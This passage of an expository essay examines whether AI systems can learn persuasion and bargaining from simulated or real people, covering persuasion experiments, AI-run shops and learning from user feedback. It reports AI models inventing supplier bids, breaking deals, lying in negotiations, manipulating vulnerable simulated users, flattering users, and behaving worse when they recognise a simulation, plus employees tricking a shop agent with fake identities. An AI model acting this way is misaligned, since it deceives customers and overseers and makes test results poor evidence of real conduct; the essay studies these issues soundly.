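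The limits changed message length, waiting time and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only equally persuasive, so the debaters apparently achieved more with each claim.

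Speed and length can explain the AI's lead over the debaters, but not why the models still matched them at a debater's pace. These were coached elite debaters who had chosen and researched the topics, and their effect was twice that of ordinary participants.

### Bargaining with trained students

A negotiator can't win just by supplying facts, because the other side loses money by giving in. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had GPT-5 bargain by text with students at the end of a business school's negotiation course. Each side knew privately what a deal was worth to it and what it would get by walking away. The score was the share of the joint gain that each side captured:

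share = (own value of the deal − own value of walking away) / (the same difference, added up for both sides)

Suppose a seller could get $500,000 for a building elsewhere, and the buyer would be better off walking away from any price above $600,000. At a price of $540,000, the seller gains $40,000 and the buyer gains $60,000, so the buyer's share of the total gain is 60%.

In 68 sessions negotiating with students over the price of a property, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the gain. It did significantly better than the students whether or not it had an added program that tracked the other side's interests and planned each round. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, and the study had no sessions in which two students negotiated over this property, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer.

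The other negotiation was about a job offer with several terms, where each side could concede what mattered less to it. The students and GPT-5 took turns at both roles. GPT-5 always had the planning program, and the students had just been taught how to trade one issue against another. Across 40 sessions, GPT-5 captured 46.2% of the gain. This was not statistically significantly different from an equal split, but with so few sessions, a moderate advantage for either side could have gone undetected.

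A share also doesn't show how much the two sides gained together. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87% of the greatest possible joint gain, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%. Copies of one model may agree more easily because they reason alike, as the name-choosing experiment with simulated societies suggested.

Older models bargained very differently in a game without conversation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three for real money. Players placed different private values on most colours, so trades could benefit both sides. With three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, and a program written for the game did best.

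But people traded only with people, and each model traded only with copies of itself. GPT-4o often offered to give more chips than it would receive, and its copies accepted. A person could have exploited that generosity, so equal results within separate groups don't show that GPT-4o would do equally well against people. Qian and colleagues suspect that the generosity came partly from post-training on cooperative conversations. GPT-5's results suggest that newer models don't necessarily bargain this way, although the two studies also differed in their rules and instructions.

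### Live trials hidden in the prompt

Earlier participants had helped to choose the instructions for the models in the 2026 persuasion experiments, though the models had not practised on the people in those experiments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or many facts and much evidence.

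Models given the basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models told to use facts moved them by 10.60, or 27% more. Some of the strategies drawn from psychology did worse than the basic instruction. The 2026 experiments on political opinions reused the most effective strategy, and the donation experiment used one that had worked in an earlier study of political action. Earlier live trials therefore contributed to the 2026 results, even though the models learned nothing during the 2026 experiments.

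This contribution was probably modest. A choice among eight strategies conveys at most three bits of information, and a designer might have guessed that facts would help. If the AI of 2026 had lost the same proportion of its effect without that strategy, its effect would have fallen from 12.9 points to about 10.2, and its lead over the debaters, who scored 8.3, would have shrunk from 4.6 points to about 1.9. The lead could shrink further, because in 2025 the most persuasive models benefited most from the instruction to use facts.

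Models also tend to argue from facts without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) found that models tried to persuade users in virtually all the everyday conversations they examined, mostly with logic and numerical evidence. People answering similar questions on Reddit relied more on personal experience and negative emotions. The winning instruction therefore strengthened an existing habit, although that habit may come from post-training.

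Persuasive models can also be trained on the reactions of real people instead of simulated jurors. This method produced the largest gain in the 2025 study. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with real people to train a reward model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 5.93 to 8.97 points, a gain of 51%. Leading models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

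Fine-tuning a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did find a gain, using written texts and 835 readers. They fine-tuned a small model first on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. The second step increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations. Part of this increase may have come from reversing harm done by the first step, since conspiracy websites are a poor model for persuading the general public. A third step, which used pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's opinions more than the other, produced no detectable further gain. Data from live trials can therefore be useful, but the benefit depends on the training method and on how good the model already is.

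### How much comes from reading alone?

Ordinary post-training also draws on human reactions. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies is better and train the model towards the preferred one. The raters may never be asked whether a reply changed their mind, but they may still favour replies that sound knowledgeable and convincing. When they do, each choice teaches the model a little about what people find convincing.

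The 2025 study allows a rough comparison of pretraining and post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues gave several pretrained models the same generic chat training, on 100,000 conversations that weren't designed for persuasion. They also tested models with the developers' own post-training. The results below come from one experiment and are averaged over many instructions, so they don't depend on picking the best strategy.

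| Model | Post-training | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Generic | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | Generic | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | Developer's | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Generic | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | Developer's | 8.4 |

With the same chat training, more extensive pretraining raised the effect from 1.2 to 8.7 points. With the same pretrained model, the developer's post-training added 2.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by more, about 3.5 points, although they probably had the same pretraining. Developers don't disclose enough to show whether human ratings, better use of facts or something else caused these gains.

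The generic training also draws indirectly on human judgments. ChatGPT wrote its example conversations, and OpenAI had used people's ratings to train ChatGPT. A model that imitates those conversations can therefore pick up some of the raters' preferences.

A clean test of pretraining would start with a model that has had no post-training. Such a model only continues text, so researchers could present each discussion as a transcript and have the model write the persuader's lines. They would have to write the instructions without using results from persuasion experiments and finalize them before any participant saw a message. The pretraining text would also have to predate modern chatbots, because recent web pages contain replies from models already trained on human ratings.

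The researchers would then randomly assign participants to talk with this model, with versions of it given different kinds of post-training, or with people writing at the same speed. They should train one version only to hold a conversation, using human chats that nobody had selected or rated for persuasiveness. Without that version, a poor result for the model without post-training might mean only that it was bad at taking turns. None of the experiments described here does all this.

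Even a model that passed this test would have learned from other people's attempts at persuasion, because its training text records many arguments and how people responded to them. But it would have made no attempts of its own, which is what matters for whether persuasion requires practice. The results so far make it likely that reading provides much of the skill needed to argue a case in text. The evidence is weaker for bargaining, because OpenAI hasn't published the tasks on which it trained GPT-5, so outsiders can't rule out that bargaining was among them.

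### Text, strangers and short encounters

Much of the AI's lead over expert debaters came from long messages and instant replies, which work in text because a person can skim or reread them. A listener can take in only so many words per minute, so the lead might disappear in speech. The tie at human speed suggests that a model could still do well in speech, but voices, faces and personal standing may help people more than models.

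Most of these experiments also involved strangers who would not deal with each other again, a limitation that matters more for institutional work. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet or paid human persuaders advised people during a ten-question quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, but the persuader tried to mislead them on about half of the questions. They chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human.

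Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not. The quiz had only ten questions, and colleagues have much longer to discover that someone's advice is unreliable. *PieArena* points to a similar risk in bargaining. When models negotiated with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to capture more of the gain, while those that left a better impression tended to capture less. Each score covers a single deal, so it doesn't include business that a liar may lose later.

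The effects of a short conversation also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the political experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect was still larger, so the fading doesn't undermine the comparison with human persuaders. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

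It is also uncertain how often such conversations would happen. Participants were paid, and *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its 2025 study, notes that people may not choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions outside an experiment.

These limits narrow the results but don't overturn them. In short text conversations between strangers, leading models can match or beat skilled people at changing opinions, and they can compete with trained students in negotiating a price. The low stakes are a more serious limit on claims about manipulation. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about people acting against their own interest, and giving part of an unexpected £1 to a children's charity hardly goes against the giver's interest.

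The skill may also be narrower than "persuasion" suggests. In the 2025 study, information about the participant added only about 0.4 points to a model's effect, and models can persuade people without planning around what the other person knows or wants. Persuading by supplying facts quickly therefore requires little of the turn-by-turn reading of people that a simulated partner is supposed to teach. Bargaining requires more of it, but *PieArena* told each side what every possible deal was worth. A manager seeking support for a new admissions system may first have to find out who can block it, what they fear losing, and whether they would admit that fear in writing.

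## Deployed systems as tests and as sources of data

Running a shop is more like the work of an organization than a ten-minute argument is, because a shopkeeper has to deal with the same customers and suppliers for months. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has had language models run shops in simulation and in reality.

### A simulated shop and a real one

In the current version of the simulation, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Its score is the money it has at the end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, finished with $10,937. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives an average of $11,182 for the later Opus 5.

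The first real shop opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Reality*, Andon's founders say they reused almost all of the original simulation's code and replaced only parts such as the simulated sales. They expected the model to study sales figures and stock the snacks that sold best.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. Employees messaged it to ask for strange products, bargain and try to trick it. One joking request for a tungsten cube led to a run of orders for metal objects, many of which Claudius sold for less than they cost. It gave discounts to many people who asked. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within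 days. It also missed easy profits, such as when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

The shop lost money. Even this test was partly staged, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler and Claudius couldn't send real emails. The customers were real but unusual, since many of them enjoyed making the model fail.

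Later shops had the same trouble. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), seven machines had by then served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit. One agent sold $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer used the offer to get $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Elsewhere, people copied an Andon employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The order failed only because a person had to approve purchases.

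Most loss-making weeks had disappeared by the end of 2025. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), attributes this to some fairly mundane changes. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused.

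Newer versions of Claude were also running the shop, and the customers had grown tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change. Employees had started trying other tricks. One convinced Claudius that a vote on the chief executive's name had elected a staff member to the job. Another got both AIs to agree to fix the price of onions in advance, a kind of contract that a 1958 American law forbids.

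Andon used what it learned to improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says that the second version draws on real deployments and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers and delays. Roboticists correct their simulators in much the same way. This method can add a new trick to the simulation only after someone has tried it on a real shop.

### Bigger businesses in 2026

Andon's founders eventually decided that real vending machines had become too easy and gave AI agents a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to run. Both agents advertised jobs, interviewed people by phone and hired staff. The results in the table come from *Vending-Bench*, a talk by one of the founders (Petersson, 2026), except for the simulated balance, which comes from Anthropic.

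| Business | Model in charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine, one year | Claude Opus 4.7 | $500 grew to $10,937 |
| San Francisco store, March to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | About $100,000 fell to $66,612, partly because of rent |
| Stockholm café, spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs |

The store made fewer than five sales a day, and running its AI cost $15,744, or 92% of its revenue. A shop with rent and staff is harder to run than a vending machine, so these results don't prove that the simulation overstates the models' ability. A fair test would put several models in charge of similar real vending machines and check whether they ranked in the same order as in simulation. At Andon's café, profits improved modestly after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini, but this comparison can't serve as such a test because Gemini had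 been in charge during the unusual demand that followed newspaper coverage of the opening.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini explained how to get the barista to apply it. GPT-5.5 was much harder to fool, but it turned down what might have been a good deal, an influencer's offer to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free.

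GPT-5.5 also concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because the records showed no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. A program that learns only from records of its own past behaviour can make the same mistake about any tactic it hasn't tried.

### What happened when Anthropic removed business training

Opus 4.8 is newer and generally more capable than Opus 4.7, but it did much worse at the simulated business. According to Anthropic, the likely reason is that Opus 4.8 didn't receive the training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents that Opus 4.7 had. Anthropic left this training out after finding that it contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. The new model behaved better but was easier to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers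 as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Opus 4.7 finished $7,945 ahead of Opus 4.8 when both were set to think as long as possible, but only $2,184 ahead when both were on the lower "High" setting. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8's longer reasoning filled its working memory, so it had to summarize its past more often and lost details.

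So practice can apparently teach a leading model to bargain and spot fraud, and these skills can carry over to a simulation that presumably differs from the training. Neither company has reported how the two models compare when dealing with real suppliers. The skills also seem fairly separate from general office competence. On AutomationBench, which tests agents on tasks in a simulated company with 47 software applications, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 completed 15.5% of tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 9.9%.

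Some of the profitable behaviour in the simulation might fail in a real market. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 set its record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. A real supplier could phone the supposed rival to check the bid, and a real customer could ask the bank to reverse the payment.

### When a model recognizes the simulation

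Models can also behave differently because they recognize that a customer isn't real. Claude Fable 5, another model that Andon tested, considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was part of the simulation. In an earlier experiment that the founders described to Latent Space, a model behaved worse after Andon told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody.

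Developers can't easily hide from a model whether it is in a simulation or in real use. The UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell real records of AI agents at work from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks. The model was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that weakening the model's internal signs of this awareness changed its behaviour only modestly, so recognising a simulation doesn't always matter much. But a model trained over thousands of simulated rounds could learn to treat simulated people differently from real ones, and its good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence of how it treats customers.

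Andon's remedy is to copy a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done so far, and continue it in simulation. Petersson says this greatly reduces signs that the model suspects a simulation, especially in the first few turns. Anthropic likewise found that Opus 4.8 had more trouble recognizing tests that consisted mostly of text from real work sessions.

Copying also lets researchers repeat an event that happened only once. An AI radio host run by Gemini had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request, so Andon replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. The method works best for a single decision, because after that simulated people supply the reactions, and errors in those reactions can build up as in any other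 simulation.

### How a conversation becomes a training signal

A deployed system can also learn from its users without simulating them. The usual process has five steps:

1. The company stores conversations, subject to its terms and the user's choices.
2. It looks for signs of success. Some users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Others give implied feedback, for example by copying an answer or asking the same question again.
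3. It trains a reward model to predict those signs from the text of a reply.
4. It trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.
5. It tries the new version on a small share of users, then releases it more widely and collects new conversations.

The records come from real users, but in the fourth step the chatbot practises against a prediction of their approval instead of dealing with them. It can exploit errors in that prediction, much as the early bargaining bots exploited their simulated partners.

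*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early large experiment by Chai, a company that offers chatbots for entertainment. Its researchers trained reward models on users' behaviour, then had the chatbot generate several replies and send the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased user retention by more than 30%. Live feedback can therefore teach a program to hold people's attention, but these measures do not show whether users were better off. A long conversation may mean that someone is enjoying it or that they find it hard to stop.

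The code editor Cursor learns from a simpler signal. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In an example from the company's 2025 account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

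so the program gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor put new versions into use and collected fresh data within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This is reinforcement learning on real people, and it works because the feature handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and gets feedback on each within seconds. Feedback on a proposal to change how a hospital admits patients may take a year.

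Users also explain in words what is wrong with a reply. Researchers at Meta and their colleagues used such comments to train a model in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). When a user objected to a reply, a model rewrote it to address the objection, and the two replies became a training example. A second method used each person's earlier conversations to judge which reply that person would prefer. Both methods improved how well the model followed instructions and adapted to individuals. Comments may be better suited than clicks to teaching social skills, because they can include a reason, such as "that's too blunt for my boss."

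### When users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training a model on their ratings can make it more likely to agree with them.

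OpenAI tested the update before release and still released it. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something about its behaviour was off, but the company gave more weight to the measured results. Testing on real people therefore doesn't protect against a bad reward if the test measures the same kind of approval that training rewarded.

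The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI had made several changes at once. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of feedback in simulation. The researchers trained small language models to win approval from simulated users who wanted, for example, emotional support or help with a booking. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while treating the others properly. Adding safety training or a second model to filter the feedback helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

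Real users may not reward manipulation as reliably as the simulated users did. The result is still worrying for anyone relying on averages to catch the problem, because a fault that affects one user in fifty hardly changes an overall satisfaction score.

### Who may use the conversations

Companies have far more conversations than they are free to train on. OpenAI's policy allows it to train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on business customers' chats. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts whether it could use their new chats for training, and said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. The change didn't apply to business customers.

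Permission to use stored conversations becomes harder to interpret when a chatbot company goes bankrupt. The conversations might be sold along with the company's software, and the buyer might want to use them for something else. Someone who confides in a chatbot today can't know which company will hold the conversation in two years.

Public collections avoid part of this problem by asking for consent at the start. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. But such collections become outdated quickly. The million-conversation version that Suh and colleagues used to train their simulated user contains only chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, and people may write differently to a newer assistant.

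### What chat records leave out

Most chats end before anyone knows whether the advice worked. Suh and colleagues limited their simulated conversations to five exchanges because 91% of the conversations in WildChat are no longer than that. A user who gets help with a letter asking for a pay rise may thank the chatbot and leave, and the record won't show whether the manager agreed, refused or held the request against them. A reward model trained on such chats learns which letters please users, although the letter has to persuade the manager.

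Even enormous collections of chats contain few examples of rare events. If one chat in 100,000 concerned a threatened strike, a million chats would contain about ten, spread across different industries, and most wouldn't show how the dispute ended. Each chat also shows an organization from only one person's side. An employee can tell a chatbot that the finance director opposed a plan, but the record doesn't include what the director said to the board or why.

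### Agents that work inside organizations

An agent that works in a company for months can see some information that chat records lack. Claudius had stock records, sales figures and customer histories. If it promised a delivery on Monday and the customer complained on Friday, its records included both messages and the cost of the refund. Agents in personnel or purchasing could learn whether a new employee stayed or a supplier delivered. Many firms could use agents based on the same model, so thousands of slow projects could run at the same time.

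The vending business gives this argument some support. The early real shops struggled, but according to Petersson they became workable after about six months. So far, though, people have done much of the learning. Staff at Anthropic and Andon read about the failures, then gave Claudius better tools and procedures. Anthropic didn't train a model specifically as a shopkeeper. Alibaba's travel company similarly used failed calls to improve its hotel negotiator's instructions. After one sale at a loss, an engineer can write a rule that the agent must check the cost first. An agent would probably need many such losses to learn the same rule through reinforcement learning, and a company can't afford many failed reorganizations.

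Watching thousands of firms would supply more examples, but it would still be hard to work out which decision caused a result, because each firm has its own staff, market and history. Suppliers would also need permission to use the most valuable records, which belong to business customers whose data is excluded from training under standard policies. Those customers have a good reason to refuse, since a company that lets its supplier learn from a successful negotiation may be training the agent its competitors will use.

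## Must the builder of a social simulator already have the skill it teaches?

Even a company with all the records it wanted would face the more basic objection that building a simulator requires the skill it is meant to teach. A simulated finance director can teach a program to win budgets only if it reacts to clever proposals as a real one would, and anyone who knew those reactions would already be good at winning budgets. Developers of booking assistants have faced a version of this problem. *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (2017) observes that a reliable simulated user is often as hard to build as a good assistant.

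Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020), in *Dialogue Policy Learning*, describe a dilemma for developers who write their simulators by hand. If a task is simple, they can write rules for the assistant directly, but if it is complex, writing rules for the simulated user may be no easier. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, give a small example. Language models playing patients volunteer all their symptoms, so a model playing the doctor never learns to ask. A developer who already knows that the doctor should ask can tell the patient to hide a symptom until asked, but Lin and Tomlin think this is not much better than telling the doctor to ask more questions.

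None of these works sets out the full argument, which has three steps:

1. To teach a social skill, a simulator must answer skilled moves as real people would.
2. To build that simulator, someone must know those answers.
3. Knowing those answers is most of the skill.

If all three are true, anyone able to build the simulator has little left to learn from it. The first is slightly too strong, since a simulator can teach something useful just by ranking the learner's options correctly, but the argument depends mainly on the other two.

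### Knowing the replies and knowing what to do

A beginner at the board game Go can learn the rules in minutes and write a program that applies them perfectly, but still be bad at choosing moves. Programs such as AlphaGo practised against copies of themselves and, as *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* (2024) recounts, kept improving long past human level, so their builders didn't need to play that well.

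Haggling is similar once it lasts more than one turn. Suppose a buyer values a used bicycle at $400 and knows how likely the owner is to accept each offer.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Gain if accepted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10% | $200 | $20 |
| $240 | 30% | $160 | $48 |
| $280 | 55% | $120 | $66 |
| $320 | 75% | $80 | $60 |
| $360 | 90% | $40 | $36 |

If the buyer can make only one offer, the best is $280, and finding it takes five multiplications. The objection is right in this case, because knowing the replies is nearly all of the skill. But with ten turns and twenty possible messages at each, there are 20¹⁰ sequences, or about 10 trillion. A computer checking a million a second would need about four months to check them all. A good buyer also adapts to the replies. If the owner can answer each message in just two ways, a complete plan has to cover 1,023 situations,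 so there are 20¹⁰²³ plans. Reinforcement learning looks for a good plan by trying a tiny fraction of them, and someone who has a table of the replies still needs to do that search.

Social situations are harder to simulate than Go, however. A few rules cover every position in Go, but no short rule predicts how a person will answer after nine turns of argument, so the simulator also needs more knowledge for longer conversations. Experiments with *Diplomacy* showed that practising against copies of oneself is also riskier when both sides can gain or both can lose. Still, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* reports that language models trained this way in a negotiation-style game scored 2.5 to 6 times as much with people as the original models did. Low original scores can make such multiples look impressive, but the models improved without a practice partner more skilled than they were.

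Other experiments separate negotiating skill from knowledge of the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including the price, colour and warranty. Each side had private priorities. In some trials one side also received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice on using it as leverage. The researchers scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible). Sellers with the list scored 0.044 lower than sellers without it, and the buyers they faced scored 0.069 higher. The sellers' lower score could be due to chance, but the list evidently didn't help them.

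The models could use the information to work out the other side's priorities. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were identifying sellers' priorities with more than 70% accuracy, and informed sellers were also much more accurate than uninformed ones. But sellers tended to make concessions without getting anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred type of car, for instance, the final price was hardly any higher. Requiring both sides to name a concession and a demand before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, showed the same main pattern.

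This is good evidence that a negotiator can know what someone wants and still bargain badly, but weaker evidence against the objection, which is about how people reply. A list of priorities doesn't show whether a buyer would walk out at $40,000, and no people took part. Liu and colleagues' buyer of Amazon products is more relevant. It practised with an untrained copy of its own model as the seller. The copy could not yet buy well, but it played a seller well enough to teach the buyer, at least when every seller was simulated.

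*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* examines the opposite case, a persuader who succeeds without working out what the other person believes. The persuader knew everything about three policy proposals, while the target knew only part. To win over a perfectly rational target, the persuader had to reveal two particular facts and hold back certain others, which depended on what the target knew and valued. The researchers showed the persuader this information in half the conditions and left the persuader to find it out in the rest. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

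| Target | o3, views hidden | People, views hidden | o3, views shown | People, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at persuading the bot when it had to discover the bot's views. It persuaded real people more often than human persuaders did in all four comparisons, but the lead was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's views. The 94% comes from 18 games. When the people with assigned values had hidden views, o3 asked about those views only 0.4 times per game. Some people volunteered their views, and others may have responded to arguments that the bot would have ignored.

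So a persuader doesn't always have to work out an individual's hidden beliefs. But o3 may have learned from its training text which arguments usually work, and that is also knowledge of how people reply. The experiment therefore casts doubt on one demanding version of the third step, but it doesn't show that a persuader can succeed without knowing anything about people.

### Where the knowledge can come from

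Someone has to know how people reply, but it doesn't have to be the builder. A finance director can react like a finance director without knowing how to win a budget. Similarly, the students in Green's role-plays reproduced the outcomes of real disputes more accurately than experts in strategy predicted them.

Records can capture such reactions. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) distinguishes simulators that follow expert-written rules from those that learn from recorded conversations. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke's dilemma applies to the first kind. Li and colleagues see a different difficulty with the second, because a developer who has records could train the assistant on them directly. On tourist bookings, their methods without a simulator did about as well as reinforcement learning, with less effort.

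That is a strong argument when the records contain good work to imitate. Alibaba's hotel negotiator reached roughly the level of human staff by learning from human-prepared examples. But imitation does little to make a program better than the negotiators it copies. With a simulator trained on the customers' side of the same conversations, the program can try other approaches and be trained on how customers might respond. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, this kind of practice produced an assistant that people preferred to the untrained one.

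Playing the customer can also be easier than serving one. *building user simulators* (2022) calls the objection a chicken-and-egg problem and rejects it for this reason. Someone using an airline's chatbot wants to book a flight, cancel one, check a booking or do perhaps a dozen other things. A program can pick a goal from the list and leave a language model to phrase the request. This works because the chatbot can decline anything that isn't on the list. A manager proposing a hospital merger can't limit the doctors' union to a list of objections, so simulating the union may be as hard as negotiating with it.

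### Moves that nobody has tried

The strongest argument for the objection is that practice leads a program to try things the records don't cover. A program that only repeats what negotiators already do has little need of a simulator. When the program tries something new, the simulated reply is a guess, and nobody knows whether it is right. Records are therefore least helpful for finding new approaches, which would be the most valuable result of practice.

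Records can support the discovery of new combinations of familiar tactics more readily than new tactics. A buyer might make a low opening offer, ask about the bicycle's history and promise to collect it that night, in an order that appears in no record. If each message is ordinary, the simulator has some basis for each reply, though its errors can still add up over the conversation. It has much less basis for responding to a threat that no buyer has ever made.

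For new tactics, developers can alternate between simulation and small tests with people, as in Jiang's procedure. The large errors that a program is most likely to exploit are also the easiest to detect. Suppose a simulator predicts that 80% of sellers will give in when a buyer repeats a demand for the fifth time, but only 30% really do. In 50 real conversations, about 15 sellers would give in instead of the predicted 40, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the mistake would be obvious. Telling a real rate of 50% from a predicted 55% would take about 400 conversations, even by the loose standard of two standard errors.

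In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) proposed a similar division of labour for an assistant that books film tickets. The assistant trains first with the simulator, then with real users. How much real practice this saves depends partly on whether correcting one error also corrects similar ones. A language model that learns from one angry seller may predict others better, but it may also predict anger too often.

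A builder who repeatedly corrects the simulator doesn't need the whole skill at the start. This approach suits haggling much better than budget proposals, which are slow to test on real people.

### What a theorem about world models implies

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, seems at first to support the objection. It concerns an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals, each with up to n stages. On every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, a program that only observes the agent's choices can estimate P with an error of at most

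√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the agent might have to make a seller the same offer many times, and choose between getting at most 20 acceptances and getting more than 20. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. The program can estimate how often the seller accepts by changing the threshold of 20 and seeing when the agent switches goals. If the true rate is 30% and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points for an agent that can handle 101 stages, and 2 points for one that can handle 1,001.

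So an agent with very general skill must have learned how its environment responds. The objection depends on the converse, that anyone who knows how the environment responds already has most of the skill. Richens and colleagues write that training a general agent is "at least as hard (and possibly much harder)" as learning an accurate model, so someone could have the model and still lack much of the skill. The theorem also doesn't require the builder to have the model first, since the agent can acquire it during training.

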